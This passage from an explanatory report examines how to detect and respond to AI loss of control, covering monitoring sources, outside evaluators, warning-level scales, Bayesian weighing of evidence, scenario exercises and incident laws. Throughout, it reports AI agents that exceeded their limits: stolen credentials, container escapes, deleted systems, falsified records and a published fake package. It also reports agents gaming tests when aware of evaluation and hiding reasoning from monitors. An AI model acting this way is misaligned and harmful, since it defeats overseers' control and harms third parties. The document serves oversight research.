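One way for outsiders to check is to get access from the developer, though this depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the four intrusions, read transcripts from beyond the period in which they occurred, and receive confidential information from employees. The first agreement ran for eight weeks. Such access lets METR look for incidents the company has missed as well as review those it has found. Preparing for the investigation led Anthropic to discover the January incident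 before METR had read anything.

The Irish Times reports in *‘You should freak out’* that the European Commission has hired METR, Epoch AI and EquiStamp, an American company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, to help officials spot signs that models might evade human oversight. The three received the contracts in late 2025 and are to build tools for judging how the risk from powerful models changes. The Commission can impose large fines under the AI Act, so AI companies have more reason to answer its questions than a researcher's.

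These experts are well placed to examine what a model can do and whether its developer has suitable protections, but less so to see whether a ministry or bank still checks the model's advice, because that depends on the customer's staff and habits. The Commission also relies on a small group of specialists. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, so it knows their systems well, but the regulator and the companies would share any mistakes in its methods.

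Bollinger and colleagues propose monitoring from open sources, meaning information available without secret access. They consider two kinds of threat. In the first, an agent escapes and acquires resources. In the second, which needs no new capability, an agent that an institution deployed legitimately goes beyond its intended limits. In December 2025, for example, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business received a routine bug to fix. Its solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

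They list 12 kinds of trace and rate each on how feasible it is to collect and how much it would reveal. Conversations that users publish score high on both, as do signs of excess in an agent's output, such as doing far more than a task requires or using highly sophisticated methods for a trivial goal. Round-the-clock activity at an inhuman pace is less useful because ordinary software can produce it too. Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings are easy to collect and are among the few sources of evidence about gradual loss of control, because they could show that an institution is coming to depend on AI.

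The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, collected more than 183,000 publicly shared conversations and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, about one in every 260 conversations. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period. These figures don't measure how common scheming is, because people are more likely to share strange conversations than ordinary ones. The rise may partly reflect more people using agents, or more interest in posting their failures. The collection is more useful as a source of real cases that laboratory tests would not produce.

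Another proposal is to monitor traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most advanced models. An escaped agent would still need computing power, so its requests would probably have to pass through these companies. Bollinger and colleagues consider this the most reliable structural detection point and write that investigators can monitor it without privileged access. But they acknowledge that the cloud companies and software vendors are the ones who can see these traces. Outsiders would need their cooperation, or a law requiring it, to get much use from this method. It would miss an agent running entirely on its owner's computers.

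A search of open sources would probably have missed the police tip, which was stored in a private database. It might have found some of the activity in the British tests, which left public messages and fake identities. Bollinger and colleagues present the method as a complement to private records and do not claim that it can detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

As systems change, monitoring may become harder even for developers with full access, and signs that investigators can read now may become unreadable. According to Eurasia Review, AISI drew on interviews with 25 experts and concluded in May 2026 that today's oversight "rests on foundations that are likely to erode" unless people act to prevent it.

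### The signs compared

The table shows how each sign would look if people kept control, lost it abruptly or lost it gradually. Several behavioural signs would look almost the same under gradual loss as under retained control, because the systems may still be following instructions.

| Sign | Control retained | Abrupt loss | Gradual loss | Does anyone measure it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scheming** | Behaviour matches in tests and real use | Systems pass tests, then work against operators | May be absent | In experiments and published conversations |
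| **Manipulation** | Vulnerable users get the same honest advice as others | Systems trick staff into granting access | Users let persuasive systems make more of their decisions | In experiments and some studies of real conversations |
| **Deception** | Agents' reports match independent records | Agents falsify records to delay a response | Errors in reports go unnoticed because nobody checks | In tests and developers' transcript reviews |
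| **Self-preservation** | Systems shut down when told | Systems disable the stop mechanism or copy themselves | May be absent, because people choose not to switch systems off | In experiments |
| **Unauthorised resource acquisition** | Systems use only the access they have been given | Systems use stolen credentials or outside computers | May be absent, because people approve each new permission | By developers and security teams, mostly in private |
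| **Goal misgeneralisation** | Systems still serve the intended goal in new settings | Systems pursue the wrong goal and resist correction | Official measures improve while real results get worse | In experiments, but seldom after deployment |
| **Drift** | Logged updates explain changes in behaviour | Systems change themselves without a logged update | Standards slip slowly and people get used to it | By some developers, with little public data |
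| **Order to stop** | Every delegated process stops in time | Some processes continue or restart | The order would work, but nobody can afford to give it | In experiments, with no regular public tests of whole deployments |
| **Time from event to detection** | Short enough to prevent lasting harm | Too long, perhaps because systems hide their actions | Nobody can say when the problem began | After some incidents, when developers disclose the dates |
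| **Reversing damage** | Staff restore systems from protected backups | Harm spreads faster than people can repair it | Recovery depends on skills that staff have lost | No common public measure |
| **Working without the system** | Staff do so in regular drills | Systems lock staff out of essential services | Staff no longer know how | Little public data |
| **Overruling advice** | Staff catch most errors, including planted ones | Staff refuse, but the system acts anyway | Staff approve nearly everything, including errors | In medical experiments, but seldom in ordinary work |
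| **Outside checks** | Outsiders choose what to examine and can publish | Systems have altered the records that outsiders need | Outsiders have access but rely on AI to interpret it | Through a few agreements between developers and evaluators |

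## How strongly each sign points to one future or the other

A sign helps tell two futures apart only if it is more likely in one than in the other. If testers would catch models cheating whether or not people were about to lose control, catching one is very weak evidence of which future is coming, however alarming the transcript is.

### A rule for weighing signs

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how far a piece of evidence should change an estimate:

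posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence in one future divided by its probability in the other.

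Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that people are on a path to losing control, and is watching for two signs over the next year. All the probabilities here are invented.

| Sign | Probability on the path to loss | Probability otherwise | Likelihood ratio | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models misbehave in tests** | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 23% | 6% |
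| **Orders to stop fail across many operators for a week** | 0.50 | 0.02 | 25 | 86% | 11% |

For the failed stop orders, the posterior odds are 0.25 × 25 = 6.25, which is a probability of about 86% (6.25 ÷ 7.25). Misbehaviour in tests barely changes the estimate because the analyst expected it in either future. A year of clean tests would be much more informative, if the analyst could trust the results.

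The 86% estimate depends heavily on the 0.02. A faulty update at one large cloud company might also make stop orders fail for many operators. If the analyst raised the 0.02 to 0.10 to allow for this, the ratio would fall to 5 and the estimate to 56%. Since there are no past cases to base such numbers on, an analyst should show how changing them affects the estimate.

The starting estimate matters too. An analyst who began at 2% would reach only 34% after the failed stop orders. The two analysts could agree that the evidence had multiplied the odds by 25 and still disagree about the resulting probability.

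Surprise at an event is a poor measure of how strongly it points to one future over the other, because the event can be improbable in both. Ajeya Cotra, who called the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face a major warning shot, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it had surprised her. Someone who thinks careless testing would have led to the attack in either future could be just as surprised and hardly change their estimate of how likely each future is.

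### Signs with a shared cause

An analyst can multiply the ratios of two signs if, within each future, seeing one does not make the other more likely. On that assumption, misbehaviour in tests and failed stop orders together would raise the probability from 20% to 88%.

Several of the seven behavioural indicators do not meet this condition. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count the coding agent that wiped a company's database as an example of deception, self-preservation and scheming. If each of these three indicators had a likelihood ratio of 3, multiplying them would give 27 and raise the estimate from 20% to 87%. But the case involved only one agent covering up one mistake, and counting it once would raise the estimate to 43%.

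The rule for signs that may be connected is

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B once A is known

If an agent that lies about a mistake nearly always appears to be scheming too, in both futures, then the likelihood ratio for apparent scheming is close to 1 once the lie is known, so it adds little evidence for either future.

Separate incidents can also share a cause. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) examines the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that summer. In all of them, some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. The incidents are partly evidence about how companies and governments ran their tests. All the models also came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Similar behaviour by another company's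 model, in ordinary use with its safeguards on, would add more evidence than another case from a badly secured test.

### More incidents or better detection?

The number of incidents the public hears about depends on how hard people look:

reports = incidents × share detected × share of those disclosed

If the share of incidents detected rises from 10% to 40%, reports quadruple even if the systems' behaviour hasn't changed. Something like this happened in July 2026, when Anthropic searched its old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found incidents going back to April. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a burst in late July, although some of them were already three months old.

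Incident rates are more useful than counts. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Anthropic's incidents affected six of the 141,006 runs searched, or about one in 23,500. A rising rate would be a meaningful sign if Anthropic repeated the same search on similar tests every few months. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a "loss of control". That number comes from one side of a lawsuit and is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents OpenAI ran or what counted as an incident.

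A rise in reports is likely in both futures, since people who are keeping control would search harder and find more. A fall could be a bad sign if it happened because a company had stopped looking.

### Models that recognise a test

The analyst's estimate fell to 6% after a year of clean tests because the analyst assumed that models on the path to loss of control had only a 5% chance of passing them all. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, might pass much more often. In the table, the chance of clean tests in the future where humans keep control stays at 20%.

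| Chance of clean tests on the path to loss | Estimate after clean tests |
|---|---|
| **5%** | 6% |
| **15%** | 16% |
| **20%** | 20% |
| **30%** | 27% |

At 20%, the tests give no evidence about whether people will keep or lose control. Clean results at 30% point towards losing control, because models that can fake good behaviour are more common in that future.

The best evidence that this happens is from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research in which models complied during an explicit evaluation and changed strategy once monitoring seemed to relax. These experiments show that models can behave this way, but we can't use them to estimate reliably how much to discount a clean test result for a model released in late 2026.

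Evaluation awareness can make bad results misleading too. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise when it found instructions telling developers to install a software package that did not exist. It opened an account on a public package index to supply the package itself. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems belonging to people unconnected with the test. The model had reasoned that on the real internet this would be an actual attack and "not okay", but it went ahead because it wrongly concluded that its surroundings were staged.

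An analyst needs to know what the model believed about its situation to interpret either kind of result. The reasoning the model writes as it works is the obvious evidence, but it may be getting less trustworthy. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

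### Models that outsiders cannot see

More than two dozen sources spoke to Mills for that article, which Axios published in November. They said Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But neither company disputed the account in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

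Companies also use some unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using an unreleased model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. As a sensible precaution, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model and closed it even to its own researchers. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not query it when they investigated, or test whether it would attack again.

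Tests of public models therefore miss some of the systems that matter most. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model used inside a company might also try to corrupt its successor before anyone outside had seen either model. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

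### What outside assessors can now check

Outsiders gained much more access in the second half of 2026. Before that, in June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mainly through a remote connection to the model. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

From 21 July to 11 August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system from the inside. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the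 public got a broad summary in October, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

Anthropic gave six METR staff what it called employee-like access, under terms set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November.

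| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models try to subvert control during training, tests and internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
| **METR** | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
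| **Transluce** | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| **Goodfire** | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

The details come from ITPro, from the assessors' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

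In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise.

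These limits matter most when an assessor finds nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious control problem, and that assessors never report a problem that does not exist. If an assessor free to look anywhere would find the problem 80% of the time, a clean report lowers the estimate to about 5%. If an assessor restricted to material the company has chosen would find it only 20% of the time, a clean report lowers the estimate to about 17%. The flaws found in the summer pilot are stronger evidence than a clean report would have been, because restrictions are more likely to hide a real problem than to make one appear where none exists.

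Apollo has negotiated the right to explain publicly what it could not examine, which will help readers judge how far to trust a clean result. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo independently establishes it, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

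Even with full access, there would be too much material for people to read. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to read transcripts. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI reading the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI, asked to check, suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound worse than it was.

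### The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels

Officials deciding how worried to be may want something simpler than a list of probabilities. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed a colour-coded scale, partly modelled on Britain's terrorism threat levels.

| Level | Main descriptions |
|---|---|
| **0, baseline** | Normal operation, with no sign of the indicators anywhere |
| **1, low** | Signs only in research or controlled evaluations |
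| **2, medium** | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| **3, high** | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system; signs becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| **4, severe** | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; and/or systems that operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
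| **5, emergency** | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; and/or a system that has successfully pursued misaligned aims, with effects cascading through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

The scale was published in February 2026 without a formal position on the current level. In its first assessment of the summer's incidents, on 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology put them at Level 2. It reasoned that the behaviour had reached real systems and that the cases shared one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

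The institute's own analysis could support a higher level. It found two indicators in the Hugging Face attack, which fits a description under Level 3, and three in AISI's most serious case, which fits part of the description of Level 4. The investigation that Wijk and colleagues published 20 days later makes Level 2 harder to defend for the Hugging Face attack.

| Level | What fits the Hugging Face attack | What does not fit, or is unclear |
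|---|---|---|
| **3** | Several indicators appeared together. About 1,200 agents coordinated. Earlier models had met the same weakness in the test environment and given up. | The agents were in a test, although they attacked a real company. |
| **4** | Agents took private data, falsified records and disguised a malicious change. Some broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that ran their commands. | The incidents were not clearly widespread. |
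| **5** | Agents spent days on an aim nobody had given them, and moved through several organisations' systems. | They never achieved that aim. People shut them out and switched them off, and the harm was not on a large scale. |

The attack easily fits Level 3. Whether it fits Level 4 depends on the words "and/or" in the description. The attack falls short if an incident has to meet everything in the first half, but meeting the second half is enough, and the attack arguably does. Level 5 would be an unreasonable reading, since the corrections worked.

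It is also unclear whether one item in a list is enough. If it were, a coding agent's deletion of a database in 2025 would already have justified Level 4, because that case involved three indicators, concealment and some harm. The same event is only a deviation, the lowest of three degrees, on the damage scale of Stix and colleagues. The institute could fix much of this by saying which items are required, whether a test that reaches real systems counts as production, and when the level should come down.

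The scale also ranks signs without accounting for how probable each would be if people were keeping control. Three indicators in one case may all come from a single lie, even though they sound much worse than one indicator.

### False alarms and missed warnings

The estimate at which someone should act depends on what each kind of mistake would cost:

act if the estimate exceeds cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed warning)

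Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. By this rule, a 5% threshold implies that a missed warning would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is easy to accept when the worst case is a catastrophe and the response is to pay for monitoring and emergency plans.

It is less helpful for deciding when to switch systems off. An analyst whose estimate starts at 20% is above the 5% threshold before seeing any sign. If shutting down an essential service by mistake would do a third as much harm as failing to shut it down when necessary, the threshold would be 25%. Misbehaviour in tests would raise the estimate to 23%, just below that threshold, while failed stop orders would raise it well above.

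A false alarm that is unlikely on any one check also becomes likely if people check often enough. In the example, widespread failures of stop orders had a 2% chance of occurring in a year in which people were keeping control. If the chance were instead 2% every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 65%, and operators might start to ignore the alarms.

Waiting for conclusive evidence can be dangerous. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4, the systems may already be widely used and act faster than people can respond. The most conclusive sign in the example, failed orders to stop, is one of the last anyone would want to wait for. Weak signs can still justify responses that take little effort and are easy to undo, such as closer monitoring or cutting off a test's internet access.

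### Why gradual loss offers few decisive signs

Most signs of gradual loss of control, like the low rate of overruling discussed earlier, also have an innocent explanation. If a ministry spends more on AI and employs fewer analysts, it may be losing the ability to judge the advice it gets, or sensibly saving money. Such observations are about equally likely in both futures, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1.

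Many weak signs can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Ten independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would have a combined ratio of about 6 and raise a 20% estimate to 61%. But fewer refusals, smaller staffs, larger budgets and faster decisions could all come from software getting better, which would happen whether or not people were keeping control. Once the analyst knows about the improvement, most of these signs add little.

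Bollinger and colleagues rate the detection value of procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as only medium. Evidence of how people respond to an agent's work would reveal more, but much of it is private. It may also become harder to get as organisations move agents from cloud services to their own computers, where outsiders can see less.

The warning levels have a similar weakness. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social, economic and other decisions. But the higher levels depend mainly on incidents, so a society could hand over its decisions to systems that all followed their instructions and still be at Level 0.

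An organisation can get better evidence by trying to work without the system. Suppose a hospital that has gradually lost control has a 90% chance of failing a one-day drill without its AI, and a hospital still in control has a 20% chance. A failed drill would then raise the estimated probability that the hospital has lost control from 20% to 53%. That is a much bigger change than budgets or staffing figures would produce, but it is still close to an even chance, because a well-run hospital can also fail a drill without software it normally uses.

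## How governments and companies plan with these scenarios

Planners use scenario sets to make decisions that cannot wait for conclusive evidence. For example, if a hospital fails its drill and the odds that it has lost control are roughly even, it still has to decide whether to train staff, change its contracts or carry on.

### Backcasting, stress-testing and shocks

GO-Science recommends three exercises for using its scenarios. In the first, backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to find the steps that would lead there and which one has to start first. Suppose they want every hospital in 2030 to be able to run for a day without its AI software. Hospitals would need to pass trial drills by 2029, so they would need enough trained staff by 2028 and funding for the training in 2027.

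A pre-mortem imagines a bad outcome and works backwards to its causes. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* describes one that researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center carried out on AI-enabled terrorism. They asked what would probably have led to an attack that caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They expected the cause to be either a poorly safeguarded model that its developer still controls or a model that anyone can download. Their subject was misuse, but planners could ask the same question about an agent that nobody could stop.

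In a stress test, officials check one policy against each scenario to see where it would fail and how they would have to change it. They can also use the test to find "low regret" measures, which would help in any of the scenarios. GO-Science's examples include reducing bias in AI models, teaching people to use AI safely, and closer international collaboration.

The third exercise tests a plan against a shock. GO-Science provides "wildcards", which it considers possible but unlikely by 2030. In one, governments rely so heavily on AI that technology companies can influence world events at least as effectively as states. A plan that depends on fining those companies might fail, because they could threaten to withdraw a service that the government needs.

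### Mandatory incident reporting in three futures

Suppose the UK required every company that develops or runs advanced AI to tell a government office within three days of discovering that a system had acted outside its authorised limits. Three of the 2024 scenarios would expose different problems with this rule.

| Scenario | What the rule would achieve | Where it would fail | How officials could adapt it |
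|---|---|---|---|
| **Unpredictable Advanced AI** | Large companies would report on the systems they run. | Much of the harm comes from open-source agents, whose developers cannot see what users do with them. | Take reports from victims, such as hospitals, and from cloud companies. |
| **Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge** | One company runs the most important system, so officials know whom to ask. | The company can report only what it detects, and evaluators doubt that they could detect deception. | Let outside evaluators search the company's records, and protect staff who raise concerns. |
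| **AI Disrupts the Workforce** | Firms would report malfunctions. | The systems mostly do what their operators expect, so biased decisions may never count as incidents. | Collect regular figures on errors, complaints and how often staff overrule the software. |

An official who used only "Knife's Edge" would conclude that the rule needed better detection. Better detection would not help much in "Unpredictable Advanced AI", where there is no single company to do the detecting, or in "AI Disrupts the Workforce", where people can lose influence without anything malfunctioning. An office that accepts reports from anyone affected, and has the staff to investigate them, would be useful in all three scenarios.

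Real cases suggest that the reporting rule should also require a minimum standard of monitoring. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and nine more to tell the police. A three-day deadline that started at discovery would have saved six days, but shortening the 72 days before discovery would have required better monitoring.

The office could have many cases to investigate. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If each notice took one investigator two weeks, 100 notices would take four investigators about a year.

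### Why the UK government does nothing in the stories

GO-Science calls its scenarios "policy off", meaning that they leave out new government policies. Planners can use a scenario without a reporting law, for example, as a baseline for judging what such a law would change.

But GO-Science itself considers it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Comparing a new policy with complete inaction makes it look better than comparing it with the laws ministers would probably have passed anyway. Officials can correct for this by testing the policy twice, once with the scenario as written and once with those probable laws added. If the companies concerned already send similar reports to the European Union, for example, a British reporting law might add much less than the first test suggested.

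### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss how AI might affect national security. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted the workshop with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises the discussion.

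The participants received a background paper in advance and spent part of the day in smaller groups. The scenarios combined three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier and how far apart they are. "ASI" in the last scenario's name stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Scenario for 2030 | State of AI | Main danger | Suggested response |
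|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Stall** | About as capable as in 2025, but more controllable | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| **Precarious Precipice** | More advanced and mostly controllable by users, but society is vulnerable | Gradual disempowerment | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| **Hypercompetition** | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
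| **Hyperpower** | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate to make sure it serves humanity |
| **Rogue ASI** | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | The end of humanity | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building one |

Controllability is one of the uncertainties, so the scenarios can vary human control while keeping capability the same. Both "Hyperpower" and "Rogue ASI" include superintelligence, but in "Hyperpower" the danger comes from the people who control it. In "Precarious Precipice", systems mostly do as they are told, but people gradually lose control. No scenario covers a system that is uncontrollable but well short of superintelligence. Such a scenario would have been the closest match for OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

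The workshop's main conclusion was that governments must prepare for the whole range of scenarios, including AI that matches or greatly exceeds human abilities within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota accept that people can reasonably doubt this timing, but argue that staying unprepared would be imprudent given the rate of progress, the money going into AI and the views of credible scientists.

Some of the suggested responses conflict. Promoting adoption is good advice in "AI Stall", but in "Precarious Precipice" people lose their place in decisions through too much adoption. Cass-Beggs and da Mota would promote reliable, controllable tools and limit automation in areas such as nuclear launch and critical infrastructure. They also suggest that governments might cap the percentage of tasks that AI automates. A sensible percentage would be hard to choose, because a ministry could safely automate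 most of its filing and still give away control by automating one decision about who receives benefits.

The organisers chose scenarios to bring out neglected risks, so the workshop is not evidence of how likely those scenarios are. A discussion also reveals little about how officials would behave under pressure. Tabletop exercises reveal more because participants have to make decisions as a crisis unfolds, often with incomplete information. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) held two while developing its indicators of lost control.

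Scenarios developed in workshops also go out of date, so governments need people to keep them current. In April 2026 the Alan Turing Institute recommended that the UK create a permanent multidisciplinary team to assess AI for national security (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*). The institute had identified 15 emerging technical approaches that might shape the next generation of AI, and it warned that the success of current methods could hide the potential of these newer ones.

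### From warnings to triggers

A warning can serve as a trigger only if people have already agreed how they will respond to it. The IST scale from the previous section is meant to help policymakers decide when to step in. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the scale's creators, explains that people can still reverse the situation at Level 3 but may be losing that ability at Level 4. Any response that relies on working controls, such as ordering a company to withdraw a model, should therefore start no later than Level 3.

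A 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation, found that neither governments nor companies had agreed on such triggers. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, identified problems at three stages:

- **Detection:** Experts disagreed about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs were best. Most detection depended on developers testing and monitoring their own models, with little independent checking.
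- **Escalation:** Companies' safety frameworks took different approaches, and none of the parties had clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response.
- **Containment:** Firewalls and malware detection were essential but might not be enough, especially if a system had already gained control of significant resources.

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of lost control and criteria for detecting it. The official definitions compared earlier differ on whether a deleted database counts, so two countries with similar emergency laws could respond to the same incident in opposite ways. They also recommend regular drills at AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and better tracking of computing resources, and suggest that governments consider making incident reports mandatory.

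After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI adopted a trigger for pausing its own research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes monitoring software that passes possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

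The rule makes stopping the default when nobody is sure what is happening. In July, eight days passed before an alert led OpenAI to investigate. The new deadlines would shorten only the time after the software detects something. The monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI's staff decide whether an alert is false, and OpenAI would bear the cost of stopping.

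### Plans for costly and impossible recoveries

Gruetzemacher argues that the right preparation depends on whether people could regain control. If they could do so only by accepting extreme losses, they need an emergency plan. If they could not regain control at all, no emergency plan would help, so they have to invest beforehand to make recovery possible. For example, engineers could give power stations physical shutdown controls that no software can override.

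The emergency plan begins with containment, which means cutting a system off from what it needs to keep running: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. People must then remove the threat before they restore anything, because an adversarial system may have left dormant copies of itself on other devices. Gruetzemacher suggests measures for three classes of severity:

| Class | If a system is working against people | If automated systems get out of hand by accident |
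|---|---|---|
| **0** | Monitor more closely, isolate particular systems, and use other AI against them | Use automatic kill switches, isolated environments and points where a person must approve |
| **1** | Shut down networks and deny access to computing power, with international help | Order emergency shutdowns and split national networks |
| **2** | Shut down power and production, and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse | Shut systems down in several countries and disconnect shared infrastructure |

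The measures for accidents trigger automatically, like the circuit breakers on American stock exchanges, which generally halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. Nobody has to make the decision during a panic, and a false alarm does little harm because trading soon resumes. Measures against an adversary need deliberate authorisation, because a false alarm at Class 2 would itself be a disaster.

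Preparation can make such decisions easier. Suppose shutting down the power grid by mistake would do a tenth as much harm as failing to shut it down when necessary. By the threshold rule in the previous section, officials should act once they think the chance of an emergency is above about 9%. If reserves of food, medicine and electricity cut the harm from a mistaken shutdown to a fiftieth of the harm from failing to act, the threshold would fall to about 2%. Gruetzemacher expects officials to be more willing to act if they know the damage will be manageable.

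He also thinks these preparations could deter a hostile system by making a takeover less likely to succeed. This is more speculative because it assumes the system would estimate its chances accurately and care about failing.

Gruetzemacher's framework has two weaknesses. During an incident, officials may not know whether recovery is costly or impossible, so they could waste time on a hopeless plan or give up on one that would have worked. He also classes gradual disempowerment as an accident, for which he recommends circuit breakers. A circuit breaker helps when people can switch the system off and return to normal, but a country that has lost the skills to run its hospitals without AI can't return to normal by switching it off.

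### What the law requires

Few governments have turned these plans into binding rules for AI companies. The table covers two laws and two American bills that Congress has not passed.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Developers of the most advanced models, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Large developers publish safety frameworks; all covered developers report critical safety incidents | Took effect in January 2026 |
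| **EU AI Act** | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models on the EU market | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | Law; the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply |
| **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act** | Developers of advanced AI in the US | Take part in a federal testing programme before deployment | Introduced in September 2025 |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | Developers of superintelligence or of systems with listed "precursor" traits | Stop building such systems, and pause advanced AI development | Introduced in September 2026 |

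SB 53 generally gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The EU Code gives its signatories between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to somewhere outside the developer's control.

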